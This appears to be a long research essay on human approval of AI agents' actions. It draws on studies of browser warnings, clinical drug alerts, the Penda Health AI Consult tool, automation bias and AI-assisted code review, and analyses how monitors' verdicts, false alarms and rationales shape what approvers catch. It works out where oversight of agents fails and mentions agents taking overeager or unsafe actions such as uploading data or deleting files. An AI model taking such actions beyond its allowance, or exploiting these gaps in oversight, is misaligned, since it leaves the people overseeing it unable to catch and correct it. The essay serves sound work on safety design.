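Researchers found habits of this kind long before people supervised AI agents. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. They had presumably learned from years of such agreements that they had to click "accept" to continue, and did the same with a dialog that offered a real choice. Habits can therefore carry over from one kind of message to another, which may partly explain why Anthropic's testers missed so many dangerous commands early in their sessions. A developer may have answered thousands of similar prompts before the study began.

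Some warnings remain effective despite repetition. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through only 7% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, they continued past 33.0% of the warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Warnings about malicious sites were almost always correct, while identity warnings often came from harmless mistakes in a site's setup. People may have learned which warnings deserved attention, much as clinicians learn to override alerts that are usually wrong.

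The difference between the browsers also gives some support to the fatigue explanation. Firefox remembered an exception by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so Chrome users may have seen more identity warnings and paid less attention to each. Akhawe and Felt treat this as one of several possible causes. Another is that Chrome did not let people bypass the warning on certain important sites, where they would probably have been more careful. This could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings people see, as CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reported.

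The same data hint that a reason may work better when people see it before they have decided whether to proceed. Chrome's main warning explained the specific problem, and people continued past 81.8% of warnings that an unknown authority had vouched for the site, but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. Firefox showed the details by default only in a later dialog, after the person had already clicked twice to continue, and the type of problem made little difference to whether people went ahead. But Firefox users who reached that dialog were already determined to proceed, and Akhawe and Felt suggest that expired certificates may simply have surprised people because the site had worked before.

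In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues used brain imaging and eye tracking to measure people's attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions phone apps requested. Attention and compliance fell more slowly when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

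If the same is true of agent prompts, some but probably not all of the decline Anthropic saw after 50 prompts would wear off overnight. Approvers might habituate less to a monitor's rationale than to a fixed warning, because the rationale's wording changes with the action. That advantage would shrink if the monitor kept using stock phrases. An approver who has read "This command affects files outside the project" thirty times is unlikely to notice when the next command affects an important file.

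### Making people notice the decisive text

Designers can make the important line in a prompt hard to skip. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested changes to security dialogs that drew attention to the information most relevant to the decision. Some changes were purely visual, while others temporarily blocked the risky option. In one experiment, participants first got used to a dialog in which one field contained nothing useful, and then critical information appeared in that field. People whose dialogs blocked the risky option were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw an ordinary dialog. So people who are used to a dialog can still take in critical information, at least when the dialog makes them wait before they can choose the risky option.

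Milder interruptions may achieve less. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tested colour highlighting, a social cue and a timer on consent notices for online tracking. None had a statistically significant effect on which buttons the 167 participants clicked. A study of that size could miss a modest effect, and many people may not care enough about tracking to change their answer even after reading the notice. Changing the default so that people had to opt in did reduce acceptance.

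People can easily miss text near an approval prompt. In Wauters's game, players most often missed the threat in "npm run analyze", a command that runs a script stored in the project. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved it. Players missed 52.5% of the threats across three commands of this type, compared with 28.4% of other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. Some players may have read the script, a dense line of code, without understanding it. A monitor could have translated it into "This script sends project data to an outside server", and an interface could have put that fact beside the button. Designs that assemble an action's history, including the one in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), try to put such facts there.

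However, if every prompt forced the approver to stop and read, she would again spend 83 minutes reading for each unsafe action, and she might well turn the prompts off, as many Claude Code users have done. A designer would have to limit the interruptions to a few cases and let the monitor select both those cases and the line to emphasise in each. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues knew in advance which field contained the critical information, but a monitor has to identify it and may be wrong. If it makes the approver stop and read about the internal figures in a report, she may think carefully about those figures and never look for the customer's password further down.

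## False alarms and stated reasons in clinical alerts

For decades, hospitals have had to decide when to interrupt busy professionals and what to tell them. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record. If the order matches a rule, an alert appears, usually with a short reason. For example, a doctor who orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, may see an alert because the combination makes bleeding much more likely. The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and proceed with the order unchanged.

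Research on these alerts covers real decisions over months or years, but the doctor chose the drug herself and already had her reasons, whereas an approver judges an action that an agent chose. Drug alerts also nearly always advise against going ahead, so the research shows how people respond to objections but little about the effect of a "safe" verdict. Objections are also mostly what an approver sees when a monitor passes on only the actions it has blocked.

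### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 drug orders are dangerous, and that the software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous orders and 99 harmless ones, so only 9 of its 108 alerts, or about 8%, are right. More generally, let p be the share of orders that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous orders that the software flags, and f the share of harmless orders that it flags. The share of alerts that are right is then

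ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When danger is rare, the share of alerts that are correct depends mainly on f, the fraction of harmless orders the software flags. If the software caught every dangerous order, the share of correct alerts would rise to only about 9%. If it flagged 1% of harmless orders rather than 10%, the share would rise to 48%.

Real alerts can be about this bad. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that one system raised alerts on 10.5% of 374,133 medication orders. Reviewers checked the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. But the researchers chose 20 drugs because physicians often overrode their alerts, so the relevant share among all the system's alerts may well be higher.

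The same arithmetic applies to monitors of AI agents. In Anthropic's tests in March, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions and caught 83% of a small set of overeager ones. If one action in 1,000 were unsafe, a monitor with those rates would block 83 unsafe actions and about 400 harmless ones in every 100,000. About 17% of its blocks would be correct, so an approver who overruled all of them would be right about five times in six.

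A written reason could help the approver find the 83 unsafe actions without investigating all 483, but only if the reasons given for true alarms differ from those given for false ones. The reasons on ordinary drug alerts often don't differ in this way. "Increases the risk of bleeding" is true of every patient who takes warfarin with the antibiotic, including one whose doctor has already weighed the risk and arranged extra blood tests.

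### What an override rate can show

Clinicians override most alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review that put the rate between 49% and 96%. *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) reports that physicians overrode 95.1% of drug interaction alerts and 90.9% of allergy alerts. These rates were as high as they had been a decade earlier, despite intensive efforts to improve the alerts.

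Doctors may override most alerts even if they read every one. In the example above, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 99 of the 108, or 92%, while a doctor who never read them would override 100%. Either doctor, with a few lapses or exceptions, could have a rate of 95%, so researchers also have to find out which overrides were mistakes. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) set out to do this in their review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

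Researchers usually judge whether an override was justified by going back to the patient's record. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which concerns drugs that can damage the kidneys, a researcher extracted the relevant facts for 300 overrides and an attending physician judged whether each was clinically justified. The reviewers agreed closely. But this kind of review shows only whether the doctor's decision was defensible. She may have dismissed the alert unread and happened to be right, just as an approver can click "allow" without looking and usually do no harm.

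Many overrides are mistakes, even if clinicians are right to reject most alerts. ECRI's *Researchers Examine Overrides of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2014) summarises a three-year study at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, in which more than 30% of overrides put patients at significant risk of harm.

### Repetition and workload

The usual explanation for these mistakes is alert fatigue, which could develop in more than one way. Clinicians might have too much information to sort through, or they might gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. Ancker and colleagues compared these two possibilities using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders and almost no drug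 alerts.

Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, but annual totals are a crude measure of workload because they don't measure how rushed a clinician was on a particular afternoon.

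Ancker and colleagues found no sign that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders declined over the following months. They mention another study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for gradual habituation is therefore more mixed for clinical alerts than for browser and phone warnings. The physicians Bryant and colleagues studied saw an average of only 1.3 interaction alerts a day, and those who saw more did not override a larger share. Such infrequent interruptions can hardly explain a 95% override rate. More likely, the alerts seldom contained anything the physicians needed to know.

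Repeated alerts also fit that explanation, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient should take two drugs together learns nothing from a second warning about them. A monitor that flags every retry of the same upload would give its approver this kind of repeat, even if the wording changed each time. All of this evidence is observational, however, and clinicians who received many reminders may have had different patients or habits from those who received few.

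In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, hospital clinicians reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. Some said poor alerts caused them little fatigue because they had stopped relying on the system. An approver who isn't bothered by prompts may likewise have stopped relying on them.

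### Adding facts, demanding a response and blocking the order

A six-month trial with 1,029 outpatient physicians tested whether adding facts about the patient made generic alerts more effective. The alerts warned about drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. One group's alerts included the patient's latest potassium and creatinine results (creatinine is a measure of kidney function), while the other group's did not. In *Prescriber response to drug-drug interaction alerts in high-risk patients*, Horn and Hansten report that the added facts did not reduce patients' exposure to the combinations. They conclude that giving prescribers this information is probably not enough to change what they do.

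This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve an approval prompt by adding a specific reason, but the failure has more than one possible explanation. Some physicians may have dismissed the alert when they recognised its title, before reaching the test results. Others may have already seen the results and learned nothing new from the alert. An approver might benefit much more from the facts about an unfamiliar command, if she reads them.

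Software can also use patient facts to decide whether to show an alert. In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) developed rules that take account of the patient's situation and could cut interruptive alerts by more than half. In the formula above, this lowers f, so a larger share of the remaining alerts deserves attention. Similarly, a monitor that found that a destination was the company's own server could drop its objection, so the approver wouldn't have to read it.

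Requiring doctors to respond to an alert is another option, but it did not work in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). The alerts warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians dropped the order in 25% of cases when they had to respond, and in 28% when they saw a standard alert that needed no response. The margin of error was wide enough to hide a moderate effect in either direction. In the security-dialog experiments, a forced pause helped people notice information that was new to them. Doctors presumably already know that warfarin and these painkillers mix badly, so requiring a response may only have added a click.

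The same research group began another trial in the same month, August 2006, with a much stronger intervention. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe an alert that blocked prescriptions of warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Its text called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, but did not mention bleeding. To get past it, clinicians had to call the pharmacy or enter that the prescription was to prevent a type of pneumonia. In the comparison group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians to warn them, which was already standard practice.

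Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the 194 blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have triggered one. The effect declined after the first three months, though a difference remained at the end. So an alert that explained very little had a large effect because it stopped the order, while the detailed potassium alerts changed nothing. The trials involved different drugs and different comparisons, so the contrast is only suggestive.

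The block also stopped needed treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders had set off alerts. One waited three days for the antibiotic, one who was critically ill did not receive it preventively, and two had their warfarin delayed, by one day and three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial early. At the start, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

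The trial's measure of success could not have revealed the problem. It counted an order as a good outcome if the clinician did not re-enter it within ten minutes, even if the patient needed the drug. Strom and Schinnar also could not say whether the benefits outweighed the harm, because nobody had measured how much bleeding the alert prevented. Similarly, a test of agent approvals that recorded only how many actions people refused would not show whether they were right to refuse them.

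A milder requirement is that clinicians explain why they are overriding an alert. In a 2016 trial, Meeker and colleagues had some clinicians type a justification into the patient's record when they prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that rarely need them. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that these clinicians' inappropriate prescribing rate was 6.1% at the end of the trial, compared with 14% in the control clinics. A year after the requirement stopped, the gap had shrunk from about 8 percentage points to about 2, as their rate rose to 10.2% and the control clinics' rate fell to 12%.

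Here the person deciding has to supply the reason. This may work because they have to think of one, or because colleagues might read a poor one. The decline after the requirement ended suggests that clinicians needed continued pressure. Requiring a reason also creates little needless work when the objection is nearly always right, as it is for antibiotics prescribed for a cold. If only 17% of a monitor's objections were right, approvers would spend most of their effort justifying harmless actions, and might soon paste in the same sentence each time.

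### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool much closer to an agent monitor. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and often work without a doctor present. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. When the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication, the model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

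Green is a tick, and yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her original decision. Penda spent a lot of effort on the boundary between the colours. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for details missing from the patient's history, so the team made that rule more lenient. The team added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert would arrive.

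One alert led a clinical officer named Njeri to listen to an infant's heart, and she heard a whoosh that suggested a congenital defect. She told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed it on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A rationale ought to lead people to look for evidence and act on what they find, as Njeri did here.

In a 2025 study, Korom and colleagues compared about 20,600 visits to clinicians who had AI Consult with about 19,000 visits to clinicians who didn't. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians to the two groups. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

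The improvement took time. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response about at least one part of the visit was still red. The tool ran silently in the other group, so Penda could calculate the same share for clinicians who saw no alerts. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, even though Penda judged the red alerts to be generally good. Treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool during this first month, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

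Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and told each clinician how their "left in red" rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Penda had also fixed delays that kept alerts from arriving in time, so the coaching doesn't explain the whole drop. A colour and a sensible rationale had clearly not been enough when the tool was slow and nobody was encouraging clinicians to use it.

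Ranking clinicians by how often they satisfy a model is risky, because a clinician can clear a red alert by following bad advice or adding a phrase that the model looks for, as well as by improving the treatment. With the tool, treatment errors were 13% less common when physicians rated the records and 21.5% less common when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger figure may partly reflect notes that had come to suit a language model. Much of the improvement was probably real, since the physicians also found fewer errors. A company that ranked its approvers by how seldom they overruled the monitor would be taking the same risk.

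There is also some evidence that clinicians learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which at least one of the model's first responses was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without it. Clinicians would be unlikely to learn how to avoid the alerts if they dismissed them unread, although some of the learning may have been in how to write notes that the model rated well. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

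### Alerts that clinicians left unresolved

The physicians' ratings show how often there was an error when the model's final response was red, yellow or green, including in visits where the tool ran silently.

| Part of the visit | Errors when final colour was red | Errors when yellow | Errors when green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
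| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red was a useful warning except for tests, where the colour meant nothing. Two-thirds of the treatment plans left in red contained an error, whereas reviewers judged only 7.3% of drug alerts relevant. The difference is partly due to how common errors were in these clinics, which made p in the formula much higher. The other third of those plans had no serious error, so a clinician who stood by her decision was sometimes right. A third of the plans marked green contained a serious error, so anyone who took the tick as proof of a sound treatment would often have been wrong. The ratings are uncertain, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained an error.

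Some unresolved alerts came before serious harm. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three of those seven, the model had given advice that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of the three concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because in those first weeks red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them. In three other cases, the model did not suggest anything safer.

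*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports results for 9,347 patients at 16 Penda clinics in a later, smaller trial that ran from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. But expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as more appropriate when clinicians had the tool.

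The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged 71.6% of the responses unjustified. Even if all 232 outright rejections were unjustified, the other 484 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least part of the advice. Because the advice was usually good, many of these clinicians had probably acted on one part of it and left out another that mattered, which a count of accepted and overridden alerts would not have shown.

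Neither the trial nor the earlier study had a group that saw the colour without the rationale. We therefore can't use Penda's results to separate the effect of the reasons from that of the colours, suggested actions and compulsory pop-ups.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians used an earlier version of the tool and had to ask for the model's comments. In 62% of cases, clinicians changed nothing in their notes afterwards. The reviewers identified harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, a risk in the clinician's first version was completely absent from the final notes.

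Penda's own audit of the same version had found no unsafe advice in 99 cases. If the true rate were near 7.8%, finding none in 99 cases would be extremely unlikely, so the two groups of reviewers were probably applying different standards or seeing different kinds of cases. In the larger review, some clinicians may also have planned the harmful treatment before the model suggested it. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong AI diagnoses can show more directly whether wrong advice changes their decisions.

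But clinicians often ignored the model altogether, so if they had been good at filtering its advice, far fewer than 58% of the harmful recommendations should have got past them. They also had an advantage that many approvers lack, because they had examined the patient and written down their own findings before reading the model's.

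## Seeing the verdict first and judging before it

Unlike the clinicians at Penda, an approver often sees the monitor's verdict before she has looked at the case, and the verdict can change what she checks. If the monitor labels the upload of the report "Unsafe", she may search the file for support, find a line of internal figures, and miss the note that clears them for publication. If the monitor flags the figures as the problem, she may read only the figures. If it labels the upload "Safe", she may stop after a glance at the file name. In each case she has done some checking, and what she saw agreed with the verdict.

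Following a monitor can also be sensible, since an approver whose judgement is worse than the monitor's will make fewer mistakes by following it. To do better than the monitor, she would have to recognise which of its verdicts are wrong. Agreeing with a wrong verdict is therefore only weak evidence of bias. The evidence is stronger if people judge the same case correctly without seeing the verdict, or if the approver overlooked a contrary fact that was easy to check.

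### Measuring how far a verdict moves people

Researchers who study advice often ask people for a judgement, show them the advice, and let them revise. They then calculate the weight of advice:

(final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement).

Suppose an approver first rates the risk of the upload at 20 out of 100. She then sees the monitor's rating of 80 and changes hers to 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the monitor's rating. A weight of 0 means she ignored the monitor, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its rating.

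An approver can be right to give the monitor's rating a high weight. Suppose the approver's errors have typical size a and the monitor's have typical size m. If neither tends to rate too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate weighted average gives the monitor's rating a weight of a² / (a² + m²). That weight is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.8 when the approver's errors are twice as large, so an approver in the second case who moved only halfway toward the monitor's rating relied on it too little. No weighting can correct an error that both make, such as mistaking a public site for a company server.

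The measure doesn't work well for yes-or-no answers. If "allow" counts as 1 and "deny" as 0, the formula divides by zero whenever the approver's first answer matches the monitor's verdict. When they differ, the result can only be 0 if she keeps her answer or 1 if she switches. Researchers can instead report the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which people adopt the monitor's verdict.

Studies should report how often approvers switch to the monitor's verdict separately for right and wrong verdicts. For example, suppose an approver disagrees with the monitor on 20 of 100 prompts, and the monitor is right on 15 of those. If she switches in 9 of the 15 cases where it is right and 4 of the 5 where it is wrong, her accuracy rises by five percentage points, even though she switches more readily when the monitor is wrong (80%) than when it is right (60%). Switching every time would have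 raised her accuracy by ten points.

Some studies count how often people's answers match wrong advice, rather than how often people switch to it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* had medical residents assess breast images in a simulation and counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This method can exaggerate the effect of the advice because it also counts residents who would have made the same mistake alone.

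### Missed events and false prompts in a flight simulator

The best-known experiment on automation bias, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people with and without a computer aid on the same events in a simplified flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever one of these called for a response. Half had the aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters said that the gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

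The aid stayed silent on 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events on which it was silent, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges in front of them showed otherwise.

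The aid still improved their total score. In *Automation*, a report to NASA that covers the same experiment, Skitka gives an average of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. That trade-off is good if all events matter equally, but it might be terrible for an approver, because one wrongly approved deletion can outweigh many harmless commands handled correctly.

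Excessive trust in the aid does not explain these errors. Students estimated that it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. In a follow-up study, Skitka described a failing aircraft engine to 70 other students and told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. When the two disagreed, the students mostly followed whichever was more reliable, with no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

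Checking may not be enough, however. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. The students had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. When an aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven had not finished checking, but the other 11 had opened every reading needed to expose the mistake.

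Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of the students who missed it looked at the readings without taking them in. A company that logs whether its approvers opened a file would therefore learn little about whether they assessed it.

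In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, telling people that they must verify, and giving them a partner to help monitor the system had no significant effect on either kind of error. Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.8 of 6 to 2.6, but they still missed as many unannounced events. An approver who knows about automation bias may therefore become better at questioning a warning but still overlook an unsafe action that the monitor has passed.

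### Whether experience protects people

Radiologists have more reason to trust their own judgement than students playing a simulator for the first time, who might have had little. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists with a made-up AI system that assigned each mammogram a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the procedure. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

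*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings, some of which were false alarms. The table shows how readers with different levels of experience did in the two studies.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | With AI |
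|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice. Some of the 80% accuracy may be due to the AI. The brain scan study includes that comparison, although each figure rests on only 30 readings. Both studies suggest that experience helps, but on the mammograms even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong.

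Experience here means skill at the task itself, not practice with the aid. A developer who has programmed for twenty years may still be new to the cloud service that an agent wants to reconfigure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, reports that both experts and novices monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Approvers usually have other tasks, since people use agents in large part to free themselves for other work.

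### Code reviewers who start from an AI's review

Code review is closer to agent approval, because the reviewer has to find problems in something another person or program wrote. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, who completed 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted problems in the code, such as a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Developers worked without help in a third of the reviews and started from a review by GPT-4 in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted problem but presented as automatic.

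| Starting point | Planted problems in the final review (median) | All problems reported (mean) | Total time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers who started from them found few of the others. If they had searched for the remaining 58% as successfully as the developers who worked alone, they would have found about half of those and finished with roughly 71%. That estimate is probably too high, because the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. Still, the developers' comments suggest that those who started from GPT-4's reviews searched more narrowly. Their reviews covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for reviews written from scratch, and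 different reviewers were more likely to comment on the same places.

When developers started from GPT-4's review, the extra problems they reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional issues at an average of 1.6 on a three-point severity scale, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. Starting from an AI's review did not save time. The time differences were not statistically significant, but developers clearly had to read the AI's comments and check them against the code. Their confidence in their reviews hardly differed between the three conditions.

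Developers in the experiment found about as many planted problems with GPT-4's review as without it. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the margin of error runs from half the odds of finding a given problem to twice the odds. A later paper, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), therefore goes further than the data when it describes the experiment as showing that an AI-written starting point is counterproductive. Developers also kept nearly everything in the complete review, which shows how much good advice can help. Tufano and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with 85 participants in which existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have missed.

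Along with a verdict, GPT-4's review included the location of each problem and why it mattered. The students in the simulator got only an instruction, and the radiologists got only a category. So a verdict can pull people towards the wrong answer even without an argument. A rationale can also determine where they look, so an approver could check the internal figures in the report and miss the customer's password.

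Tufano and colleagues did not test a bare verdict such as "needs changes", so their experiment can't separate these two effects. It is also one of the few controlled experiments in which a language model gave the advice. Fluent, assured prose might well make automation bias worse, but the studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly. Reasons may also make people more willing to accept the verdict, apart from any effect on where they look.

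### Asking people to judge first

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted her own. They did not test this, but other researchers have tried it on different tasks.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions. One asked for an answer before the suggestion appeared, another made people wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

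| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who used the forcing designs did much better than those who saw its suggestion at once, but still much worse than people with no AI. These results combine all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they are not evidence that judging first works better than a delay or a button.

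Total accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. With the forcing designs, people resisted more bad advice but apparently also used less good advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For approvals, it may be worthwhile if the monitor sometimes passes destructive actions, but not if it mostly errs by blocking harmless ones.

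People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at an average of 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them a little less, but across the whole group those differences could have been due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. These people also benefited more on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. The other participants' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

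Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing designs could widen the gap between people who enjoy hard thinking and those who don't. But both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy hard thinking and from 9% to 26% for the rest. An approver's job is closer to spotting the problem than to devising the ideal replacement, so the benefit might be fairly even. However, the participants were paid online volunteers looking at photographs of food, and nothing bad happened if they chose the wrong ingredient.

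### When experts judge first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's output before or after making their own judgement. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those above a threshold. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving their own answers.

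Radiologists who saw the AI first agreed with 71% of its flags, compared with 65% for those who judged first. They also followed it more when it was wrong. On findings that experts usually agree about, they were right 62% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 66% for those who judged first. When the AI was right, they were more accurate, at 96% compared with 94%. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI first and 90% for the others. The AI alone scored 94%. The experiment had too few radiologists to reliably detect small differences in accuracy.

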